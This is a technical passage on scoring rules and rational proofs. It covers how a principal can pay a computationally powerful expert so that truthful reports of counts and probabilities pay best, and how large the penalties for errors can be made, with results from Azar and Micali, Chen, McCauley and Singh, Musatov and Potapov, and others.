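The effect of such a claim depends on the rule. Suppose the host has only two guests, and the true chances are 1/2 that both come, 1/4 that only Alice does, 1/8 that only Bob does, and 1/8 that neither does. The table gives the expert's average payment for reporting the true chances, for reporting 1/4 for each list, and for claiming 1 for each list.

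| Rule | Look-ups | True report | 1/4 for each list | 1 for each list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, constant +1 | 4 | 1.344 | 1.250 | −1.000 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | −1.213 | −1.386 | 0.000 |
| Second outcome drawn from the report | 2 | 1.344 | 1.250 | 2.000 |
| Second outcome drawn with equal chances | 2 | 1.086 | 1.063 | 0.500 |

Under all four rules, the true report earns more than the other genuine distribution. But under the logarithmic rule and the draw from the report, the impossible claim earns the most. The host can't properly draw from a report that adds up to 4, but any list she draws will have a claimed probability of 1. An expert who claims 1 everywhere earns 2 every time, as much as an honest expert could average if he knew the outcome for certain.

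Azar and Micali warn that an expert might profit by doubling every reported probability. Under their own rule, with equal chances for all outcomes, he would lose by it. They don't give the calculation, but it takes one line. If D′ is any list of numbers at all, whatever its sum, the average payment is

$$
1 + \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_x D(x)^2 - \sum_x \big(D'(x)-D(x)\big)^2\Big),
$$

and this is highest if every number equals the true probability. In the two-guest example, doubling everything lowers the average from 1.086 to 1. The weaker penalties of this rule thus come with protection against a kind of cheating that Azar's cheaper-looking draw would reward.

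With other rules, the principal must check that the report is a real distribution. Azar and Micali note that she can often do this quickly for a Bayesian network in which each variable depends on only a few others. Otherwise she can demand a separate proof that the probabilities add up to one, which could itself be a rational proof.

### Looking up groups of outcomes

A principal who can ask for the total probability of a group of outcomes needs even fewer look-ups. Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, extended scoring rules from separate outcomes to quantities that can take any value on a scale. Azar and Micali credit them with the idea of scoring cumulative probabilities, but don't write out such a rule in either of their own papers. Two such rules are easy to derive from the two-outcome Brier rule.

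For the first rule, number the outcomes from 1 to m, and let F(t) be the reported probability that the outcome's number is at most t. The principal observes the outcome, then draws a threshold t at random from 1 to m − 1 and looks up F(t). Let b be 1 if the outcome's number is at most t, and 0 otherwise. She pays exactly as in the count scheme, with F(t) as the forecast of b:

$$
2 - 2\,\big(F(t)-b\big)^2 .
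$$

The payment lies between 0 and 2, and computing it takes a single look-up. If the true cumulative probability is G(t), reporting a false F(t) lowers the expert's expected payment by 2(F(t) − G(t))² when threshold t is drawn. Every threshold is equally likely to be drawn, so misstating the value at any of them lowers his expected payment overall. The correct cumulative probabilities also determine the probability of each single outcome, because D(t) = G(t) − G(t − 1). The rule is therefore strictly proper. It also discourages incoherent reports, such as an F that falls as t rises, because each value earns the most on average when it is true, regardless of the other values reported.

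Statisticians use the same squared errors without the random draw. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, defines the ranked probability score as the sum of (F(t) − b)² over all thresholds t. For real-valued outcomes, an integral replaces the sum, and Waghmare and Ziegel list the result, the continuous ranked probability score, as strictly proper. A forecaster with a few dozen possible outcomes can add all the terms, while the principal with a million outcomes pays on one term drawn at random. The principal's average payment matches the full sum apart from a fixed factor and constant.

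The second rule scores a guest list one guest at a time. The expert states the chance that Alice comes, then the chance that Bob comes if Alice does and the chance that he comes if she doesn't, and so on. After the host acts out her week, she pays a Brier score for each guest, using the forecast that matches what the earlier guests did. This takes 20 look-ups, and she pays between 0 and 40 in total. She can also pick one guest at random and pay only the score for that guest, which takes one look-up and costs her at most 2.

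The conditions are essential because without them the expert would give only a separate chance for each guest, and the host could not tell whether the guests' decisions are related. If Alice and Bob each come half the time, for example, they might decide independently, or they might always come together or not at all.

The rule is strictly proper. Any false report must misstate the chance for the next guest in some situation that can really arise. The expert loses money on average there and gains nothing elsewhere, because each forecast affects only the payment for that guest in that situation. The resulting probabilities for the complete lists always sum to one, whatever conditional chances between 0 and 1 the expert reports.

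The same method works for any numbered set of outcomes if binary digits replace the guests, and the principal can compute the conditional chances from cumulative probabilities. If there are eight outcomes and number 6 occurs, she looks up F(4) to find the forecast chance that the outcome would be in the upper half, then F(6) to divide that half into 5–6 and 7–8, and finally F(5) to separate 5 from 6. Each look-up halves the range, so a million outcomes take about 20 look-ups. If the expert gave the earlier digits no chance, she can score the remaining ones as if he had said 50 percent. Averaging the digits' scores keeps the payment between 0 and 2. This confirms Azar and Micali's unproved claim that a bounded rule can work with logarithmically many cumulative look-ups, although they may have had a different rule in mind.

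This doesn't conflict with their theorem about a quarter of all outcomes, because the theorem counts look-ups of single probabilities, and one cumulative probability may be the sum of half a million of them. The expert has to do that addition instead of the principal. Azar and Micali object that this can be a serious burden. An expert may know the probability of each outcome without knowing the cumulative ones. The two parties also have to agree on an order, and if he has already added up the probabilities in a different one, he may have to start again. Azar and Micali prefer their own random rule, which works with single probabilities. The extra addition wouldn't matter to an expert with unlimited computing power, but a real one might charge for it.

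### When observing the outcome is expensive

The principal can obtain a sample bit by evaluating a formula once. In other settings, observing the outcome may take much more work than calculating the payment. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider a home exam in which students report their own scores and can cheat freely. The teacher can re-examine some of them in class. She wants each student's grade to match his competence, on a scale from 0 to 1, with as few re-examinations as possible. A student's performance on the day may vary, but on average it equals his competence.

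Meir and colleagues conclude that if a teacher grades the students she re-examines by a proper scoring rule and gives the others the score they reported, students will report truthfully only if she re-examines everybody. If a student reports x and then scores s when re-examined, the rule gives him 2sx − x², which on average is highest if x is his true competence. But a student with no competence who reports a small score ε instead of 0 loses ε² if she re-examines him and gains ε if she doesn't. To deter him, she has to re-examine almost everyone who reports a score near zero, and she can't re-examine students who report higher scores any less often.

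They state the result even for a teacher who gives unexamined students a fixed bonus on top of their reported score, but the last step of their proof fails in that case. Suppose the bonus is 3/4 and the teacher re-examines a student who reports x with probability

$$
1 - \sqrt{\frac{3-2x}{3+6x}} .
$$

Under this rule, each student's expected grade rises as his report increases up to his true competence and falls beyond it, so he does best by reporting honestly. If competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher re-examines only about 40 percent of the class. But the grades are far too generous, because a student with no competence receives 3/4.

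The teacher's problem is hard because unexamined students must get at least the score they claim. A principal buying a count doesn't have this constraint, since she has no reason to pay more for a higher number. If drawing the sample bit took a lot of computation, she could pay a flat 1 nine times out of ten, whatever the expert reported, and draw the bit and pay the Brier score the rest of the time. As long as the expert doesn't know in advance whether she will draw the bit, a false report lowers his expected payment by 0.2(q − p)² instead of 2(q − p)², and the true count is still his only best answer.

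For the exam, Meir and colleagues propose what they call Linear Verification. The teacher re-examines a student with a probability equal to his reported score x. If she doesn't examine him, his grade is x + 1/4. If she does, it is 2s − 3/4, which no longer depends on his report. For a student with competence t, the expected grade is

$$
(1-x)\Big(x+\frac14\Big) + x\Big(2t-\frac34\Big) \;=\; \frac14 + t^2 - (x-t)^2 .
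$$

On average, the mixture of the two grades behaves like a Brier score, although neither grade is one by itself. A student with a competence of 0.6 expects a grade of 0.61 if he truthfully reports 0.6 and 0.57 if he reports 0.8.

If competence is spread evenly, the teacher re-examines half the class. An honest student's grade is too high by (t − 1/2)² on average. The excess is largest, at 1/4, for the weakest and the strongest students, and averages 1/12 over the class. An examined student who scores 0 receives −3/4, so the teacher must also be able to give negative grades.

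A more general version, Polynomial Verification, lets her reduce the excess or the number of examinations, but makes the grades harsher. In one variant, she re-examines with a probability equal to the square root of the report. The largest excess falls to 4/27, or about 0.15, and the lowest possible grade is about −0.35, but she has to examine two thirds of an evenly spread class. Halving all the examination probabilities reduces that share to one third without changing the expected grades, but the lowest possible grade drops to about −3.85.

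If the second exam reveals competence exactly, she can do much better without a scoring rule. She gives a minimum grade, without a second exam, to anyone who claims that grade or less. She re-examines the others with a probability that rises with the grade they claim, and gives 0 to anyone she catches lying. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme that meets their requirements is both more accurate and needs fewer examinations. They calculate that, for the distribution of American SAT scores, she could keep the average excess below 5 percent of the grade by re-examining 20 percent of the students.

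## How large the penalty for a wrong answer is

Under a strictly proper rule, the expert earns more on average by telling the truth than by giving any false answer, but the rule may not guarantee how much more. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, Chen, McCauley and Singh point out that a lazy expert may not bother to answer correctly unless doing so raises his pay by some minimum amount. Before the principal relies on such an expert, she needs to know the least he could lose by answering wrongly.

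She can make that loss as large as she likes by multiplying every payment by the same number. But this also multiplies her budget, the largest payment she may have to make. To compare schemes, we can scale all payments to lie between 0 and 1. The reward gap is then the smallest average loss from a wrong answer, taken over all problems of a given length. For any other budget,

$$
\text{smallest penalty} = \text{budget} \times \text{reward gap}.
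$$

If the reward gap is 0.01 and the expert ignores differences of less than a dollar, the principal needs a budget of at least 100 dollars. Adding a fixed sum to every payment raises the principal's costs without changing the penalty.

Some researchers fix the penalty and others fix the budget. Azar requires every wrong answer to cost the expert at least 1,000 dollars, then asks how fast the budget grows with the length of the problem. Chen, McCauley and Singh keep the budget at 1 and say a scheme has a "utility gap" of γ if a wrong answer costs more than 1/γ, so a small utility gap means a large penalty, despite the name. *Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server* (Takeuchi, Morimae and Tani, 2019) uses "reward gap" for the loss itself and credits the idea to Guo and colleagues.

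### The price of a one-dollar penalty

In the count scheme, a misreport costs the expert 2(q − p)² on average, with payments between 0 and 2. If his count is off by one, he loses 2/4ⁿ on average, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ for a formula with fifty variables. Scaling the payments to between 0 and 1 halves the loss, so the reward gap is 1/4ⁿ. To make the expert lose one dollar for miscounting by one on the fifty-variable formula, the principal would need a budget of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ dollars, whereas the world economy produces roughly 10¹⁴ dollars' worth of goods and services a year.

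She would have to spend most of this budget. An honest expert earns 2 − 2p + 2p² on average, which is always at least 1.5, or three quarters of the maximum. The table compares this with other purchases.

| What the principal buys | Reward gap | Budget for a one-dollar penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count, 50 variables | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ dollars |
| Majority verdict, 50 variables, no ties | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 560 trillion dollars |
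| Exact count, 20 variables | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 trillion dollars |
| Number of acceptances among 10,000 reply cards | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million dollars |
| Fraction of assignments that work, for errors of at least one percentage point | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 dollars |
| Whether any guest list works, at fixed prices of 1, 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 | 2 dollars |

In the majority scheme, where the expert answers only yes or no, a wrong answer costs him the difference between p and 1 − p, which is 2/2ⁿ of the budget if one more than half of the assignments work. If 60 percent work, it costs him a fifth of the budget, so a five-dollar budget is enough for a one-dollar penalty. The reward gap describes the worst case, and the principal can't tell beforehand whether she is facing it.

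A polynomial budget can still be unaffordable, as in the example of the reply cards. In Azar's scheme for counting the 1s in a list of n bits, the budget grows with n², far more slowly than 4ⁿ, and Azar says that polynomial budgets and losses give the expert "very strong incentives". But for ten thousand cards, which the host could count herself in an afternoon, his standard penalty of 1,000 dollars would require a budget of 100 billion dollars.

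### Why a better rule doesn't help

When payments are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no payment rule for a single sample bit has a larger reward gap than the Brier rule. To see why, let N = 2ⁿ, let g be the reward gap, and let sₖ be how much more an expert who has reported the count k earns if the sample bit is 1 than if it is 0. Then sₖ lies between −1 and 1.

When the true count rises from k to k + 1, the average payment changes by sₖ/N for reporting k and by sₖ₊₁/N for reporting k + 1. Reporting k + 1 must pay at least g less on average than reporting k before this step and at least g more after it, so sₖ₊₁ must exceed sₖ by at least 2gN. There are N steps from a count of 0 to a count of N, and s can rise by at most 2 in total, so 2gN² is at most 2 and g is at most 1/N², or 1/4ⁿ. The Brier rule reaches this limit.

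Drawing more sample bits helps the principal only a little. Take two formulas that differ on a single assignment, which satisfies one but not the other. If she makes d random draws, the chance that any of them hits this assignment is at most d/2ⁿ. Unless one does, she sees the same sample bits for both formulas and pays the same for any given message. The average payment for each message therefore differs by at most d/2ⁿ between the two formulas, and the reward gap is also at most d/2ⁿ. With a hundred variables and a million draws, a one-dollar penalty still requires a budget of more than 10²⁴ dollars.

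### Coarse errors and sampling

The small penalties are less of a problem if the principal needs only an approximate answer. An error of ε in the fraction costs the expert 2ε², however many variables the formula has. To make this loss one dollar, the principal multiplies all payments by 1/(2ε²), which makes the largest payment 1/ε² dollars. For an error of one percentage point, the multiplier is 5,000 and the largest payment is 10,000 dollars.

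But she can also estimate a fraction without an expert, by drawing random assignments and counting how many work. Takeuchi and colleagues use a standard bound for this kind of estimate. After T draws, the chance of being off by ε or more is at most

$$
2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}.
$$

Setting this to 5 percent gives T ≈ 1.84/ε², or about 18,400 draws for an accuracy of one percentage point. The budget and the number of draws both grow with 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy takes either a hundred times the money or a hundred times as many draws.

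If a one-point error costs one dollar, an honest expert earns at least 7,500 dollars on average, so the principal saves money by sampling if a draw costs her less than about 40 cents. If a penalty of a tenth of a cent is enough to motivate him, he earns at least 7.50 dollars, and sampling is cheaper if a draw costs less than 0.04 cents. Evaluating a formula of ordinary size on a computer costs far less than that, so she has little reason to hire an expert for rough answers.

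Sampling doesn't work for exact answers, and the penalty for a small error is too small for a person to notice. With twenty guests, the host could try all 1,048,576 lists herself. If she paid the expert instead, she would need a budget of more than a trillion dollars to make an error of one list cost him a dollar. With a hundred guests, she can't try every list, and the count scheme gives her the right number only if the expert cares about differences of about 10⁻⁶⁰ of his pay.

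### The limit on polynomial budgets

A principal might conceivably find a payment with a much larger reward gap by studying the formula's structure instead of drawing random assignments. Azar proves a limit on the gap that applies in this case too.

The theorem involves the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. It resembles NP, except that the principal may toss coins when she checks a certificate. If the answer is yes, some certificate passes with probability at least two thirds, and if the answer is no, every certificate passes with probability at most one third. An MA oracle is an imaginary source of correct answers to such questions. Someone who queries it in parallel has to write down all the questions before seeing any answers.

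According to the theorem, a polynomial-time principal with a polynomial budget and one round can buy answers to exactly the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time computation can settle with parallel queries to an MA oracle.

One half of the proof uses the fixed prices, paying 1/2 for a "no" without a certificate. A good certificate earns the expert at least 2/3 on average and a bad one at most 1/3, so a wrong answer costs him at least 1/6. The verifier works out all the MA questions herself, sends them to him in one message and pays for each separately, so her budget equals the number of questions.

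The other half shows that someone with an MA oracle could do without the expert. Suppose the principal's budget is 1,000 dollars, every message earns a whole number of dollars on average, and a wrong answer costs at least one dollar. For each i from 0 to 1,000, the oracle's user asks two questions:

- Is there a message that earns at least i dollars on average and leads the principal to conclude "yes"?
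- Is there a message that earns at least i dollars on average and leads her to conclude "no"?

The highest i with a positive reply is the best average payment that any message can earn, and only the correct conclusion reaches it. So 2,002 questions are enough to determine the correct conclusion.

Each of these questions belongs to MA, because the message can serve as the certificate. The checker can't calculate the message's average payment exactly, since it may involve an exponential number of coin sequences, but she can simulate the payment many times and take the mean. She only has to tell i dollars from i − 1, so she can tolerate an error of just under half a dollar. The number of simulations needed grows with the square of the budget, and a little over two million are enough for 1,000 dollars. If the budget were exponential, the oracle's user would need exponentially many questions and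 the checker exponentially many simulations, so the argument would fail.

Azar concludes that exact counts require an exponential budget under standard assumptions, though the argument shows only that the budget must grow faster than every polynomial. MA questions lie within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If a polynomial budget could buy exact counts in one round, answers to MA questions would be enough to compute the counts, and by Toda's theorem the whole hierarchy would collapse to a low level. Azar adds that a fixed number of further rounds wouldn't help, because the questions a polynomial budget can buy would still lie inside the polynomial hierarchy.

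A weak point in the proof is that Azar's payments for MA questions violate his own definition, which requires the average payment for every message to be a whole number. A certificate may pass with any probability, so the average payment may include a fraction. If the best message earned 700.40 dollars on average, the check for 701 dollars could pass or fail.

The conclusion about counts still holds if the thresholds are a quarter of a dollar apart. An unreliable reply can then raise the highest threshold for either conclusion by at most one step, while the correct conclusion is at least four steps ahead. Some of the questions are no longer strictly MA questions, because they have no reliable reply. But they still lie within the lower levels of the polynomial hierarchy, so the hierarchy would collapse as before if exact counts could be bought cheaply.

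### The same limit for quantum computing

The same problem arises when the expert has a quantum computer and the principal has an ordinary one. In *Rational proofs for quantum computing*, Morimae and Nishimura (2018) designed payments for this case, but the reward gaps are exponentially small. They left open whether larger gaps are possible.

The scheme that Takeuchi and colleagues developed shows how severe the problem can be. The principal wants to know the probability q that a quantum circuit outputs 1. This probability is the sum of a huge number M of positive and negative terms, which mostly cancel out. Any single term is easy to compute. She picks one at random, tosses a coin that is slightly biased according to the term's value, and uses the result as her sample bit. The bit is 1 with probability

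$$
\frac12 + \frac{q}{2M},
$$

and she pays the expert by the Brier rule for his report of q.

For a circuit with ten qubits and twenty gates, M is about 10¹¹⁷. Even a gross misstatement of q hardly changes the stated probability of the sample bit, so the penalty is on the order of 1/M². The expert earns almost exactly 1.5 whatever he reports and whichever value the sample bit takes. By comparison, overstating the fraction of satisfying assignments by 1/3 for a #SAT formula would cost him 2/9.

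Takeuchi and colleagues report that Morimae and Nishimura proved the following conditional result. If one expert, one round and a fixed budget could give a reward gap that shrinks only polynomially, then every yes-or-no problem that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time would lie in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most researchers think this is unlikely. Takeuchi and colleagues achieve a constant reward gap, but they need either a second expert or an unproved cryptographic assumption.

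### Larger penalties for easier questions

The principal can impose larger penalties if she buys answers to a narrower range of problems. Chen, McCauley and Singh work out this tradeoff exactly for a principal with very little memory.

A principal with logarithmic running time takes at most a fixed multiple of log n steps for a problem of length n. She can't read the whole problem, and the answer may depend on a part she never looks at. All existing schemes for her have reward gaps that shrink as the problem grows, though only polynomially. To get larger penalties, Chen, McCauley and Singh let her run for polynomial time but restrict her memory and her coin tosses to a fixed multiple of log n bits. This is enough memory to store a few counters and positions in a long text.

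The theorem covers one-round schemes in which the expert may send a message of polynomial length. With a utility gap of γ, the principal can buy the answers to exactly the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time computation can settle with at most a fixed multiple of γ parallel queries to an NP oracle. γ may be constant or grow with n, for example like log n or the square root of n.

Suppose a host wants to know whether the largest group of guests who all know one another has exactly twelve members. She asks an expert two NP questions: whether there is such a group of twelve, and whether there is one of thirteen. She pays the same fixed prices for each reply and averages the two payments. If the true size is twelve, an honest expert hands over a group of twelve, says "no" to thirteen and earns 3/4. He earns 1/2 if he either hides the group of twelve or invents a group of thirteen. The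 reward gap is 1/4, so a one-dollar penalty needs a budget of only four dollars.

If there are a hundred guests and she wants the size of the largest group, she can ask about every size from 1 to 100. Each reply counts for a hundredth of the payment, so the reward gap falls to 1/200, and she must offer 200 dollars to make a wrong answer cost the expert one dollar. She could instead pay him one dollar for each member of the group he hands over, which would cost her at most 100 dollars.

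The proof that γ questions can be bought follows the same pattern. The expert sends his replies to all the NP questions in one message, with a certificate for each "yes", and the principal pays him the average of the fixed prices. She fines him if his conclusion doesn't follow from his replies. If a false conclusion does follow, at least one reply must be false. The principal has little memory, so she checks certificates with a randomized procedure that accepts a false one with probability at most 1/3. A false "yes" therefore has an expected payment of at most 1/3, while an honest "no" earns 1/2. Each false reply lowers the expert's expected payment for that question by at least 1/6, which lowers the average by at least 1/(6γ).

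To prove the converse, Chen, McCauley and Singh divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2γ intervals, each half as long as the guaranteed loss. For each interval, they ask the oracle whether any message has an average payment in it, and whether any message with the answer "yes" does. The average payments of two messages in the same interval differ by less than the guaranteed loss, so every message in the highest occupied interval must give the same answer as the best message, and that answer is correct. When γ is 10, this takes 40 questions.

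These are NP questions rather than MA questions because the principal tosses so few coins. For example, twenty tosses have about a million possible results, so a checker can go through them all and calculate a message's average payment exactly. The theorem doesn't cover the count scheme for #SAT because that scheme needs one toss for each variable.

Chen, McCauley and Singh say that even with a constant utility gap the principal can solve many important optimisation problems, such as finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances. This is true of questions such as whether the largest group has exactly twelve members. But nobody knows a method for determining whether its size is odd that uses a fixed number of NP questions, regardless of how many people there are.

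## Asking one expert several dependent questions

In the count scheme, the expert cannot influence the sample bit, because the principal evaluates the formula herself. He can gain some influence if she asks him several questions and one answer affects what she asks next or how she pays him later. Azar and Micali point out that he might then lie on an early question, accepting a small loss to earn more on later ones.

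He can gain from this because honest answers don't all earn the same. Under the Brier rule, an expert who truthfully reports a fraction p earns on average

$$
2 - 2p(1-p),
$$

which is 1.5 if p is one half and rises to 2 as p approaches 0 or 1. He earns more when the sample bit is easier to predict. With a single question, p is a fact about the formula, and he can't change it.

Suppose a host with twenty guests asks an expert how many guest lists satisfy her formula. If more than half do, she will book the garden and ask how many lists suit it. Otherwise she will book the hall and ask how many lists suit the hall. The true count is 524,289, one more than half of all lists. Half of the lists suit the garden, and none suit the hall. If the expert tells the truth, he earns 1.5 on average for the second answer. If he gives the first count as 524,288, he loses about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² on that question,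 but the host wrongly books the hall and he earns 2 for an honest second answer.

The expert's answer to one question can also serve as the sample bit for scoring another. Say the host has many possible menus and calls a menu popular if more than half of all guest lists work with it. She wants to know what fraction of the menus are popular. She can draw a menu at random, but she can't tell whether it is popular, so she asks the expert and uses his reply as her sample bit. If half of the menus are popular, an expert who reports this and judges the drawn menu truthfully earns 1.5 on average for the fraction. If he instead claims that all menus are popular and calls the drawn menu popular too, he earns the full 2. Lying about the drawn menu may reduce his pay for that answer very little. If the menu works with 49 percent of the lists and he says 51 percent, he loses 0.0008 on average.

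### Making the early payments outweigh the later ones

Azar and Micali remove the temptation by giving each payment more weight than all the payments that depend on its answer. They scale every payment to lie between 0 and 1, and write Δ for the smallest average loss from a wrong answer to a single question. The principal then multiplies the i-th payment by γ^(i−1), where

$$
\gamma = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.
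$$

Since 1 − γ equals 1/(1 + Δ), the weights of all the payments after the first add up to

$$
\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} \;<\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \;=\; \Delta .
$$

A lie on the first question costs the expert at least Δ. Even if it raised every later payment from 0 to 1, he would gain less than Δ, so he would lose money overall. The same argument works from the second question onwards, because all the remaining weights are smaller by the same factor.

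The idea comes from work on market scoring rules with discounted payments, which used it to show that honesty is approximately the best strategy. Azar and Micali can make honesty exactly the best strategy because their expert reports whole numbers, so any lie is off by at least one and costs him at least a definite amount.

That amount is already tiny for one question, and the weights shrink it further. With twenty variables, Δ is 4⁻²⁰ and γ is almost the same. The third of three payments therefore has a weight of about 4⁻⁴⁰, and an error of one in the third count costs the expert about 4⁻⁶⁰, or 7.5 × 10⁻³⁷. To make this loss one dollar, the principal would need a budget of about 1.3 × 10³⁶ dollars. Each further question multiplies the required budget by about a trillion.

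Lying on the first question isn't necessarily more costly. The lie itself costs at least Δ, but in the worst case the later payments make up for nearly all of it. The guaranteed net loss is

$$
\Delta - \gamma - \gamma^2 = \Delta\gamma^2,
$$

which is exactly the smallest loss from lying on the third question.

The theory requires only that Δ is positive and that the principal can write it down with polynomially many digits. She can then calculate the payments in polynomial time, however small they are.

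### The forecast has to come before the draw

In the menu example, the expert must report the fraction of popular menus before the host draws one. In Azar and Micali's 2012 sketch, the principal instead draws a random case and settles its sample bit before asking for the overall count. This order works if she puts each question to a separate expert who knows nothing about the draw, as they assume at first. But they then replace all the experts with one, who knows the sample bit because he has just reported it to her. He could report a count of zero or the maximum, whichever matches the bit, and collect the full payment. They also remark that the principal may reveal her coin tosses, which is safe only if the expert has already committed to a count.

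Musatov and Potapov, and Azar in his thesis, avoid the problem by asking for the overall answer first. The weights still follow the dependence between the questions. The host now asks about the drawn menu last, but the payment for it still has the largest weight because the payment for the fraction depends on what the expert says about that menu.

### The counting hierarchy

Asking whether more than half of the menus are popular involves two majorities, one over menus and one over guest lists. Such questions form the counting hierarchy, which Wagner introduced as a counterpart to the polynomial hierarchy. Level 0 contains the questions that can be decided in polynomial time, and level 1 is PP. A question on level k asks whether more than half of all cases have a property that can be decided on level k − 1. By Toda's theorem, level 2 contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

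Azar and Micali proved that payment schemes with a fixed number of rounds can settle exactly the questions in the counting hierarchy. A round is one message from the expert and the principal's reply. With k rounds, a scheme can settle every question on level k and none above level 2k + 1.

Musatov and Potapov give a simple proof of the first half. They assume that the principal already has a scheme for deciding whether a single case has the property. The scheme pays the expert an amount R between 0 and 1, and he loses at least Δ if he answers dishonestly. The principal adds one round before this scheme.

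1. The expert says yes or no to the question whether more than half of all cases have the property.
2. The principal draws a case at random and tells him which one it is.
3. They run the existing scheme on that case, and it ends with a verdict.
4. She pays him R/2, plus Δ/4 if the verdict on the drawn case agrees with his first answer.

Cheating in step 3 lowers the average of R/2 by at least Δ/2 and can gain the expert at most Δ/4, so he plays the inner scheme honestly. The verdict is then a genuine sample bit, and he does best to give the answer that holds for most cases. (The principal first alters the question so that exactly half can't occur.)

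To see why the bonus must be so small, suppose the host has five menus and three guests, and so eight possible guest lists. Three menus are popular, working with five lists each, and the other two work with none. Most of the menus are popular, so the right answer is yes. For the drawn menu, the host draws a random list and pays the expert 1 if his verdict on the menu matches what happens with that list. A wrong verdict lowers his expected payment by at least 1/4, so Δ is 1/4. The table compares an unweighted scheme, which pays R plus 1 for agreement, with the weighted one, which pays R/2 plus 1/16 for agreement.

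| First answer | Verdict on the drawn menu | Average payment, unweighted | Average payment, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Truthful | 1.375 | 0.4250 |
| Yes | Always "popular" | 1.375 | 0.2500 |
| No | Truthful | 1.175 | 0.4125 |
| No | Always "unpopular" | 1.625 | 0.3750 |

With the weights, the expert earns the most by answering truthfully. Without them, he earns the most by giving the wrong answer and then calling every menu unpopular. The three popular menus are only narrowly popular, so he loses little by misjudging them.

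Proving the second half of the theorem means computing the expert's messages without his help, working backwards from the last one. The average payment for a given last message depends on how many of the principal's coin sequences lead to each payment, so computing it is a counting problem. Finding the message with the highest average also requires a search, and the counting and search together take two levels of the hierarchy.

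The value of the message before the last depends on the best reply to each possible result of the principal's coin tosses, so it takes another count and another search. After k rounds this comes to 2k levels. The calculation needs many questions to level 2k, each depending on earlier replies, and Azar and Micali place such a series one level higher. (They thank Lance Fortnow for finding an error in their first proof of this half.)

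### Where the two ladders differ

The theorem leaves a wide range for each number of rounds. One round can settle every problem on level 1 and none above level 3, and two rounds can settle every problem on level 2 and none above level 5. Musatov and Potapov asked whether k rounds might settle exactly the problems on level k. They found that an exact match would resolve an old open problem.

Suppose the principal has a long series of questions and needs the answer to each before she knows what to ask next. They show that if she could settle each question in k rounds, she can settle the whole series in k rounds. In the garden example, the expert can send both counts in one message. The host reads the first count, works out which formula the second one is for, and only then draws a random list for each. When each question takes more rounds, the principal runs the schemes for all of them side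 by side. She needs extra rounds only when a question depends on her coin tosses, because the expert can't answer it before she has tossed the coins.

Nobody knows whether the counting hierarchy has the same property. A series of dependent PP questions can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, but a single PP question may not be enough. If k rounds matched level k for every k, PP would contain the polynomial hierarchy.

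The payments for such a series are R₁/2, ΔR₂/4, Δ²R₃/8 and so on. With a hundred questions, the last payment has a weight of about Δ⁹⁹/2¹⁰⁰, which the principal can still write down. But the proof has a gap, because Musatov and Potapov compute Δ from the questions that the principal actually asks, and their Δ is smaller for longer questions. By lying on the second question, the expert may steer her towards a shorter third one. This raises Δ and therefore the weight of his second payment, and he may gain far more from that than he loses by lying. She can close the gap by computing Δ from the longest question she could ask, so that the weights don't depend on his answers.

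Adding a majority on top of a k-round scheme takes at most one more round, as the menu example shows. On the counting ladder, adding a majority to one level gives the next level by definition. It is not known whether k + 1 rounds can do more than this.

Musatov and Potapov also show that a scheme with i + j rounds can be cut in two. The principal plays the first i rounds, then hands the record of the conversation to a second expert and asks him how much the first could still expect to earn. The second expert names an amount E and plays the remaining j rounds himself. If these rounds lead to a payment of R, she pays him

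$$
\frac{R}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{4}\Big(1-(E-R)^2\Big).
$$

The first term is large enough to make the expert play honestly. The second is highest on average if E is the true mean of R, so squared error elicits an expected payment here, just as it elicits a probability in the Brier rule.

Their last result on the two ladders is that if, for some k, k + 1 rounds can settle no more problems than k rounds can, the counting hierarchy has no levels above 2k + 1. The proof starts from the fact that k rounds are enough for level k. Level k + 1 adds one majority and therefore one round, but by assumption the extra round is unnecessary, so k rounds are enough for level k + 1 too. Repeating this step shows that k rounds are enough for every level, and everything that k rounds can settle lies on or below level 2k + 1.

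They add that they don't know whether k + 2 rounds would then also be no better than k + 1, but their own proof implies that they would be no better. If k rounds are enough for the whole counting hierarchy, they are enough for every problem that any fixed number of rounds can solve, because all such problems are in the counting hierarchy.

### Threshold circuits

All these schemes have exponentially small penalties, but the penalties are much larger if the principal asks about a list short enough to store. In their 2012 paper, Azar and Micali noted that a scaled-down version of the counting hierarchy, for computations with logarithmic memory, is equivalent to circuits of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers. They asked whether payments would also match this version. Azar answered this in his thesis for a principal who works in logarithmic time and can look up any single bit of the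 problem.

A threshold gate has m inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least t of them are 1. If t is 1, the gate computes "or", and if t is m, it computes "and". To learn the output, the principal buys the number of 1s among the inputs with a Brier payment on a single random input, as in the reply-card example, and compares that number with t.

A circuit of depth d has d layers of such gates, and each layer takes its inputs from the one below. An election with a hundred districts of a hundred voters each is a circuit of depth 2. A candidate wins a district with at least 51 votes and wins the election with at least 51 districts. The principal can find out who won by looking at a single ballot:

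1. The expert announces how many districts the candidate won.
2. She picks a district at random.
3. He announces how many votes the candidate received there.
4. She picks one of the district's ballots at random, reads it, and pays him for both numbers.

The ballot is the sample bit for the number of votes, and the district's result as the expert reports it is the sample bit for the number of districts. If the payment for the votes lies between 0 and 1, an error of one vote costs him 1/10,000 on average. The payment for the districts must therefore stay below 1/10,000 in total, or he might misreport a close district to match his forecast. An error of one district then costs him about 10⁻⁸. To make the smallest penalty one dollar, the principal needs a budget of about 100 million dollars. A third layer, with a hundred states of a hundred districts each, would raise the budget to a trillion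 dollars.

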